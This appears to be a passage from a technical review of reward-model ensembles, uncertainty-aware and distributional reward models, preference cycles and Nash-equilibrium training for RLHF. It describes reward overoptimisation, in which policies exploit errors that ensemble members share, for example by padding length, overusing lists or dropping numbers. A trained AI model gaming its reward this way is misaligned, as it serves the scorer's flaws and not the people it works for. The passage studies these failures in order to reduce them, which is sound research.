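There is a good argument for some pessimism. Optimisation favours overrated answers, so the mean is likely to be too high for the answers the policy ends up giving, especially those on which the members disagree. The right amount of pessimism is harder to determine. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary, but say this is for simplicity and the two need not be equal. Linking them makes some sense, because a small β lets the policy move further and also increases the penalty for disagreement. But the resulting penalty can be extreme.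 Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in many of their PPO runs, which would imply λ = 50, whereas λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests.

Some methods produce the optimistic formula unintentionally. They draw answers from the starting model, weight each one by exp(r/β), and train the policy to imitate the weighted sample. If a randomly chosen ensemble member scores each answer, the expected weight is E[exp(r/β)], so uncertainty raises an answer's weight. With β = 1, B's expected weight is about 1,790 and A's is about 1,100. Averaging the scores before taking the exponential reduces B's weight to about 270 and restores the ordinary policy. A noisy LLM judge inflates the weights of uncertain answers in the same way.

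### What an average of correlated scorers is worth

Averaging helps less when the members make similar errors. Let each of J members have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², so dividing by J² gives

variance of the average error = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J.

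An average of k independent scorers would have an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent scorers the ensemble is worth:

k = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

Five members with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent members. Adding more members can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The same assumptions also determine how much the members disagree. The expected variance of their scores around their own average is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For five members with σ² = 1:

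| Correlation | Error variance of the mean | Worth in independent scorers | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

As the correlation rises, the members agree more and their average becomes less accurate.

In the earlier best-of-16 calculation, the response picked by a single scorer with an error variance of 1 had an expected quality of 1.25. Averaging the scores of five ensemble members raises this to about 1.40 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 1.61 if their errors are independent.

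The earlier limit on how far a winner's score overstates its quality, √(2v log n), also applies to an ensemble, with v as the error variance of the mean if the errors are normal. For 16 answers, the limit is 2.35 with one member, 1.82 with five at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.05 with five independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also show that the winner is, on average, at most 2√(2v log n) worse than the best answer in the group. This second limit is loose, as the average loss never exceeded 12% of it in their simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers. Both limits still hold if earlier scores influence which answers come next, provided that the errors meet the same conditions given everything that came before. Policy training can break this requirement, because the policy learns from the scores and moves towards answers that the ensemble overrates.

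### Errors that every member shares

If all five members give a long answer an 8, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and get three extra points from each member for its length. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any quantity h(x, y) to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

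A variance penalty acts only on errors that differ between ensemble members, which averaging already reduces. Neither the penalty nor taking the minimum score corrects an error that every member shares. To find such an error, a developer needs information from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers.

A second model can supply this information only if the researcher accounts for its errors. Suppose four judges make independent errors with a variance of 1, and the researcher measures those errors by subtracting the score of a reference model whose own error has a variance of 1. The reference model's error enters all four differences with the same sign, so each measured error has a variance of 2 and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The four judges then appear equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges, even though their actual errors are independent.

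This complicates one of Afrin and Shihab's own results. They measured the errors of four reward models from three model families, using a fifth, held-out model as the reference, and found that the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. They give no confidence interval, and noise in the reference could account for much of the shortfall from four. They propose measuring the errors against two references that make unrelated mistakes, so that the covariance between the two sets of measured errors excludes the references' noise. Such references are hard to find outside tasks with checkable answers. Their two reference models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

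### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter model in place of the true reward. In some runs they flipped a quarter of that model's labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The five members of each ensemble differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

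In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers and ensemble members of 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the final true score above that of an average single member, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but the mean did so only with clean labels. In PPO training without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to reduce its performance.

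Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human comparisons, and they built five-member ensembles of two types, from one pretraining run or from five. When each scorer picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model with 11 billion parameters preferred the winner to the original policy's summary in the following percentages of cases:

| Scorer | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
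|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| One pretraining run, mean | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Five pretraining runs, mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Five pretraining runs, minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Five pretraining runs, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 |

At the two larger model sizes, where the ensemble's members came from mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The cautious rules did slightly better only for the smallest models.

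The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. On assistant dialogue, reducing the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's average score from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five reward models from the same pretraining run, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 when the five came from different pretraining runs. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, there was no such fall over this range. However, the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. When a separately trained language model judged the policies from the largest reward models, it found more cases in which further optimisation made the answers worse.

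Some errors survived even in ensembles whose members came from five separate pretraining runs. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three members alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to answers far from the reward models' training data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

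The two papers may disagree partly because of what each used as the true reward. If the model standing in for the true reward overrates long answers as much as the ensemble does, the test counts length as quality and cannot detect the shared error. Coste and colleagues' success is therefore good evidence that ensembles remove errors peculiar to one member, but much weaker evidence that they remove errors many models share.

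Banerjee and Gopalan instead multiplied the KL penalty by the standard deviation of the ten members' scores, which penalises the policy more for moving towards answers that the members disagree about. They trained the small language model GPT-2 this way forty times to continue film reviews, and compared the results with ordinary PPO runs that moved equally far from the starting model. On a larger reward model, the starting model averaged 0.19, the adjusted runs 0.22 and the ordinary runs 0.34. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.11 with the adjustment and 0.24 without. Banerjee and Gopalan describe the adjusted method as more stable and less risky. But if the results are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the adjusted runs would score below the starting model's average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, because the adjustment also removed most of the gain.

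### A direct comparison of the rules

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on the same records. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models scored them. The language model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt. It gave at least one correct answer for 44 problems, so no rule could have got more than 44 right.

The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the variance penalty and weighting members by their error covariances each picked 13, a method that models shared biases picked 11, and the best single member picked 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically distinguishable from zero. Averaging five members beat the average single member by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the selected answers' scores overstated their quality. On that measure, only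 the covariance weighting did at least as well as the mean.

With 120 problems from one task and such a weak policy, the test could easily miss a real difference between the rules, but it still gives a developer little reason to prefer a complicated one. Afrin and Shihab also used 80 pairs of answers to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error, but the limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

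### How good the uncertainty estimates are

A cautious rule is only as good as the spread it uses. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to get that spread: 20 small output networks on one frozen language model, eight sets of lightweight adapters that change the language model itself, repeated runs with dropout switched on, and a Bayesian linear output layer. Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u, which the paper combines into an interval r ± cu, where c is fixed. When comparing two answers, the paper counts a prediction as confident if their intervals don't overlap.

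The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 output networks after training on UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons, and relatively poorly when it was a general-purpose model. *RewardUQ* notes that most earlier work used general-purpose models, so some of that work's weak results may reflect that choice.

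The ranking depends on how the paper combines accuracy with confidence. Its score is

confident and correct / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − confident and wrong / ((1 − w) + 0.2w),

where w is the share of comparisons that the model gets right and the numerators are also shares of all comparisons. Suppose w is 0.8, and the model is confident about half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. The score is then 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or about 0.37. A model with the same accuracy and no uncertainty at all would be confident every time and score 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36, or about 0.40. The score can therefore favour a model that ignores its uncertainty over one whose caution is informative. To limit this, *RewardUQ* first discards settings with poor calibration when it tunes each method.

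Calibration measures how closely predicted preference frequencies match actual ones. For two representative model sizes, the average gap between the two was below 0.1, and the actual frequencies fell outside the predicted intervals by less than 0.01 on average. The second figure can be low just because the intervals are wide, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the actual frequency. The output networks on a general-purpose model became much worse calibrated at 32 billion parameters, so scaling up doesn't guarantee better estimates.

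*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of a particular training run. All its tests use fixed pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. An optimised policy produces answers unlike these, and Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles whose members all made the same mistakes on such answers.

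## When people disagree: score distributions and preference cycles

The reward models in an ensemble can give nearly identical scores to an answer that people disagree about. If 60% of annotators prefer B to A, five reward models trained on many of their comparisons will all score B about 0.41 above A, and the small spread between the models does not reflect the 40% who prefer A. A scorer can represent this disagreement by returning a distribution for each answer or by judging answers in pairs.

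### Randomness in ordinary preference models

Standard preference models already treat each comparison as a random event. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person who compares two things draws a momentary utility for each and picks the one with the higher draw. Suppose the draws are independent and normal, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Their difference is then normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂², so

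P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from the same account with different noise. If each utility is r plus an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the difference between two draws follows the logistic distribution, so the probability of preferring the first answer is sigmoid(r₁ − r₂). The learned score r sets the location of the utility's distribution. A reward model with one output allows for variation between judgments, but the amount of variation is the same for every answer.

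A single win rate doesn't determine how much an answer's scores vary. Suppose a reference answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 beats it 76% of the time, and so does one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.65. A second reference with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 distinguishes the two, since the first beats it 8% of the time and the second 36%. Each of n answers has a mean and a standard deviation, but shifting all the means or rescaling everything leaves the win rates unchanged, so there are 2n − 2 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 pairs to estimate them from. Three answers give only three win rates for four unknowns, while five answers give ten win rates for eight unknowns.

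This only works if the draws are independent and normal. An annotator in a generous mood may raise both utilities equally, and comparisons can't detect that shift because it cancels, just as the free constant does. A win rate also doesn't separate disagreement from indecision. B could win 60% of comparisons because 60% of people always prefer it, or because everyone prefers it 60% of the time. To find out which, a developer would have to ask the same people the same question more than once.

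### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotation but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they were applying. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave that information out, which greatly harms the students who need it.

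Let u(a, z) be the utility of answer a in hidden context z, and let p(a, b) be the share of contexts in which a has higher utility than b, counting ties as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer a by the average of p(a, b) over all answers b. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward function that can give each answer any score.

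The reason is that the best fit makes the slope of the loss zero for every score. Leaving out a small regularisation term, this means

Σ_b sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and it rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This ranking matches the order of the average utilities if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, but otherwise it may not. Suppose the grades in the two-answer example are people's opinions, so that everyone gives A a 7, while 60% give B an 8 and 40% give B a 2. As with single judge calls, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first despite its lower average, whereas a least-squares fit to the grades would rank A first.

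The average is the better guide only if people's grades are comparable, and one person's 2 may mean the same as another's 5. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't record how strongly anyone feels.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. If we add an answer C that everyone grades 5, A beats B 40% of the time and always beats C, for a total of 1.4, while B beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. The fit now puts A first, even though B still beats A in 60% of comparisons. If a policy writes the answers, the ranking also depends on how often it writes each one. When A and B are equally common, A comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a fitted reward model depends on the policy that generated its training data.

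Annotators can exploit this dependence. Suppose everyone thinks C is the worst of the three, and 60% prefer B to A. With honest comparisons, B's total is 1.6 and A's is 1.4. If the 40% who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 1.2 and A comes first. The comparisons are then identical to those in the previous example, so no one can tell from them whether these annotators actually prefer C to B or are only pretending to.

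An LLM judge that scores one answer on behalf of several people has to weigh their interests itself. Suppose B is a travel plan that three people would grade 8 and two would grade 2. With equal weights it scores 5.6, but if the judge moves a tenth of the total weight from the satisfied travellers to the others, the score falls to 5.0. This change does not affect A's score, because everyone grades A 7. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Gemini-3-Flash chose such weights for reworded versions of plans for eight people. Changes in the weights moved a score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation across versions, though they explained only about 5% of the variance. Fixing the weights before the judge sees any plan removes this source of variation.

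### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each annotator had used. A detailed reply to a dangerous request rates well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its distribution should be wide. They report that the method detected the hidden criterion, and that ranking answers cautiously made the reward model much less likely to prefer the output of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

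Later methods differ in their training data and in what their spread means. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train a model called URM on ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and they compare two ways of training it. The first, maximum likelihood, minimises the average of

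log σ + (rating − μ)² / (2σ²),

which is lowest when σ² equals the average squared distance between the ratings and μ. For B's grades, that gives μ = 5.6 and σ² = 8.64. The second draws a score from the distribution and minimises its squared distance from the rating. The expected loss is (μ − rating)² + σ², so training pushes σ towards zero however much the ratings vary. Lou and colleagues found that σ fell to around 0.01.

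*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduces QRM, a model that does not assume ratings are normally distributed. It predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes. For quantile τ, the loss is τ times the absolute error if the rating is above the prediction and 1 − τ times the absolute error if it is below. For B, 40% of ratings are 2 and 60% are 8. At τ = 0.25, predicting 2 gives an average loss of 0.6 × 0.25 × 6 = 0.9, while predicting 8 gives 0.4 × 0.75 × 6 = 1.8, so the model learns to predict 2. At τ = 0.5, it learns to predict 8. The gap between the two predictions shows that opinions of B are split.

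A second network then chooses weights for the attributes based on the prompt, and QRM uses them to average the attributes' quantiles. This averaging can remove the separate peaks that conflicting preferences produce, although Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution that can keep them. If an answer always scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal, every averaged quantile is 0.5. A true mixture would put half its probability on 0 and half on 1. QRM can therefore hide a conflict between attributes, though it can still preserve disagreement within one.

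Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train PURM, the model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, on comparisons alone. PURM gives each answer a normal distribution of scores and predicts the preference as the average of sigmoid(z), where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The software estimates this average by sampling z. A smaller spread reduces the loss when the model already favours the preferred answer, and a larger spread reduces it when the model favours the rejected one.

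As with Thurstone's formula, one win rate can't determine both the gap and the spread. A gap of 0.41 with no spread predicts that B wins 60% of the time, and so does a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of about 3.6. The network can learn about σ only from the results of comparing an answer, and others like it, with many different answers.

On RewardBench, the distribution models did about as well as similar models with one score per answer:

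| Model | Distribution | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| URM, sampled regression | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| URM, maximum likelihood | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| QRM | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| PURM | 84.2 | 82.9 |

The rows use different training data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Both URM rows start from the same reward model, which scored 84.4. Most of the improvement comes from training that model further on ratings, with an ordinary single output. The best-scoring URM version is the one whose σ shrinks towards zero. The version that models the spread of ratings did slightly worse than the single-score model, although Lou and colleagues expect it to do better on noisier data.

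### Disagreement or ignorance

The spread in these models' scores may reflect disagreement between people, which more data won't remove, or gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could reduce. Lou and colleagues intend URM's σ to measure disagreement, and they use differences between three URMs to measure the gaps. But σ was also much larger on multiplication problems with random numbers than on text like the training data. The paper's examples are correct products, which people have no reason to disagree about, so much of that spread must come from gaps in what the model has learned.

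PURM's uncertainty also mixes conflict between labels with unfamiliarity of the text. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the uncertainty was highest with about half reversed, as expected if it measures conflict. It also rose on legal, mathematical, Chinese and Japanese texts that were unlike the training data. In the same tests, an ensemble of five ordinary reward models showed neither pattern clearly.

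Sun and colleagues measure an answer's uncertainty by how much its score distribution overlaps with those of other answers, and subtract ten times the average overlap from μ. In PPO training, this raised the policy's best win rate against GPT-4o's answers to 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model and 50.3% for the best ensemble rule. Subtracting σ instead worked less well, as did drawing each reward at random from the distribution.

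But overlap depends on the mean as well as the spread. Suppose every σ is 1 and the other answers all have mean 0. An answer with mean 0 overlaps with them completely and gets a reward of 0 − 10 = −10. An answer with mean −3 has an overlap of about 0.32 and gets −3 − 3.2 = −6.2, so the worse answer gets the higher reward. An answer with mean 3 gets −0.2, which widens the gap between it and the average answer from 3 points to nearly 10. Real answers are more varied, which weakens the effect, but some of PURM's gain may come from this wider gap instead of from caution about uncertain answers.

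Dorka suspects that QRM beats the single-score model because it handles conflicting annotations better, but he leaves training on raw conflicting labels to future work. He also trained a policy to avoid low quantiles, and its answers had higher low quantiles and a similar average score. Those figures are QRM's own predictions, so they don't show that fewer people disliked the answers. In a newer proposal, Hahami and colleagues intend the spread to describe ignorance rather than disagreement. A direct test of whether a model has learned disagreement would compare its predicted spread for an answer with the spread of many people's ratings of that answer. None of the three papers makes this comparison in its main experiments.

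Whether uncertainty reflects ignorance or disagreement matters when developers discard or penalise uncertain answers. Lou and colleagues kept only the half of their preference pairs with the lowest uncertainty, which turned a harmful training run into a successful one. Such a filter removes unreliable scores when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, but when people disagree, it removes the questions on which their values differ, and the policy learns nothing about them.

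### When no scores can reproduce the preferences

Suppose three equally large groups rank three new answers, D, E and F, as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | E | F |
| 2 | E | F | D |
| 3 | F | D | E |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer D to E, groups 1 and 2 prefer E to F, and groups 2 and 3 prefer F to D, each a two-thirds majority. Matching these majorities with one score per answer would require r(D) > r(E) > r(F) > r(D), which is impossible. Each individual's preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when the groups are combined.

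Each answer beats one rival two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, so all three have the same Borda count. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. More data or a larger network wouldn't close this gap.

Independent random scores can also form a cycle, as with nontransitive dice. Suppose a judge gives answer D a score of 2, 4 or 9, E a score of 1, 6 or 8, and F a score of 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. D then beats E in five of the nine possible combinations, E beats F in five, and F beats D in five, although all three answers have a mean score of 5. A model that stored these distributions would reproduce the cycle. Normal distributions can't form a cycle, because in Thurstone's formula the answer with the higher mean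 always wins more than half the time, whatever the values of σ. The same is true of PURM.

When three answers are scored independently, the weakest of the three majorities in a cycle can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%, so independent distributions can't reproduce the two-thirds cycle. The groups' preferences exceed this limit because a user's group determines all three scores together. A developer who knows each user's group can add it to the reward function's inputs, like any other omitted input, and give each user their favourite answer.

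### Training on a function of pairs

A developer who doesn't know the group can still use a function of two answers, P(y beats y′ | x). It returns one number for each ordered pair, and P(y beats y′ | x) + P(y′ beats y | x) = 1. Here it would return 2/3 for D against E, E against F, and F against D. Munos and colleagues train such a preference model on people's choices, for example by starting with an LLM prompted to compare two answers.

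This function doesn't say which policy is best, because every fixed choice loses to another. Munos and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that its answer wins. They look for the policy π with the best result against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

If both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In the example, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against a policy that always gives D, it wins half the time when it gives D, a third of the time when it gives E and two thirds of the time when it gives F, so it wins (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 of comparisons. It also wins half of comparisons against a policy that always gives E or one that always gives F. A policy that always gives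 D wins only a third of the time against one that always gives F.

Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to compare the equilibrium with ordinary reward training. Each of their three types of people has one strong preference and is indifferent about the other two pairs. If one type makes up 32.3% of people and the others 33.8% each, the equilibrium gives two of the answers 33.8% of the time each and the third 32.3% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model scores one answer slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises this score always gives that answer. If the smallest group becomes slightly larger than the other two, the policy switches completely to a different answer.

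The switch is this abrupt only without a KL penalty. In the example, the highest and lowest scores differ by about 0.02. If the KL weight is 0.1 and the starting model gives the three answers equally often, reward training would change their shares only to about 37%, 33% and 30%.

When one answer beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In the earlier example with A, B and C, B wins 60% of comparisons with each rival, so the equilibrium always gives B. Unlike the Bradley–Terry ranking, this choice doesn't depend on how often C appears in the data. But 40% of people get an answer they would grade 2. The preference function records which answer each person prefers but not how strongly, so the equilibrium doesn't protect a minority with strong preferences.

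Average score and win rate can rank policies differently even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose one policy's answers all score 1, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, at 2, but the first wins about 58% of comparisons between them. Which policy is better depends on whether a few excellent answers can make up for many slightly worse ones.

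### Finding the equilibrium

Training against the latest version of the policy can cycle between answers. If the policy mostly gives D, F earns the highest reward. Once F is common, E does better, and then D again. Nash-MD, one of Munos and colleagues' algorithms, trains against a blend of the current policy and the starting one. They prove that if the policy can adjust the probability of every answer separately, Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a KL penalty. A second algorithm uses a running average of past weights as the opponent. They tested the approach by training models to summarise Reddit posts.

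The KL penalty also settles which equilibrium to aim for, since a game without one can have several. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the objective strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other, so there is exactly one equilibrium π*. In it, each answer's probability is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y beats π*) / β).

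This resembles the solution for ordinary reward training, except that the answer's win rate against the policy replaces its score. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. B's win rate is always 0.1 higher than A's, whatever mixture of A and B they are compared with, so the equilibrium gives B 73% of the time. Training on the Bradley–Terry scores, which differ by 0.41, would give B 98% of the time. The same β therefore keeps the policy much closer to the starting model in the game, where payoffs can differ by at most 1.

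In this kind of training, an answer no longer has a fixed reward. Against the equal mixture, D's reward is 1/2, 2/3 or 1/3 depending on which rival the software draws, and its average reward changes whenever the mixture does. The preference function stays the same, but training now aims for the equilibrium instead of the highest average score.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a new direction in theory, pursued because formulas like Bradley and Terry's rule out cycles in advance. It notes that Munos and colleagues' analysis takes the preference function as known. A 2024 analysis by Ye and colleagues also covers learning the function from data, but assumes the true function belongs to a finite set of candidates.

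### Cycles in LLM judges

LLM judges can also make comparisons that don't fit any ranking. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, collected answers to 580 questions from two chat benchmarks and had judges compare them in pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. The table gives the percentage of sets of five answers that contained at least one inconsistency, with this standard method and with their own:

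| Judge | Standard method | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69 | 17.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03 | 8.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 24.33 | 6.01 |

These figures overstate how often cycles occur. A set of five answers contains ten groups of three, so GPT-4o's 24% corresponds to roughly 3% of groups if inconsistencies in different groups are independent. The definition also includes cases that aren't cycles, such as when a judge calls D and E equal and E and F equal but prefers D to F. Wang and colleagues found that most inconsistencies involved ties. Even their "circular" category includes cases where D beats E, E beats F, and D ties with F.

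A judge with a consistent scale can produce such results. Suppose the judge scores answers D, E and F at 5.8, 5.4 and 5.0, but favours whichever answer comes first unless the other is more than half a point better. The verdicts for D against E and for E against F change with the order, so the software records both as ties. D beats F in both orders. The result counts as an inconsistency, but it comes from position bias and the rule for recording ties, and the scores correctly describe the judge's view of the answers.

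TrustJudge reduces ties by adding up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and picking the most probable outcome. If the judge prefers D with 90% confidence in one order and E with 55% confidence in the other, D wins instead of tying. Agreement with human-checked comparisons also rose, from 78.67% to 81.51% for GPT-4o. But this measure counts a tie as a mistake when one answer is better, so even breaking ties at random would raise it.

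Wang and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts on pairs of answers with the grades from 1 to 5 it gave each answer separately. For GPT-4o, the two conflicted in 27.95% of pairs. They attribute much of this to the coarse scale, because two answers can both get a 4 even if the judge prefers one of them. Using a 100-point scale and averaging over the judge's probabilities for each grade reduced the conflicts to 22.60%. For Llama-3.1-70B, they fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Coarse grades explain some of the conflicts, but most remained. Some may not be errors, since an answer can have a lower average score and still win most comparisons, as B does against A in the two-answer example.

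The inconsistencies that remain after these corrections could be true cycles, but noise that varies from call to call can also produce them. A judge that chooses at random on each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time. A judge with a true cycle, in which each preferred option wins two thirds of the time, produces one in a single round of comparisons only 33% of the time, so counting cycles is a poor way to tell the two apart. Measuring each pair's win rate works better, and about 36 independent calls per pair put a win rate of two thirds two standard errors above one half. If the judge returns the same verdict on every call, a single round is enough to show that its preferences form a cycle, although people might not share those preferences.
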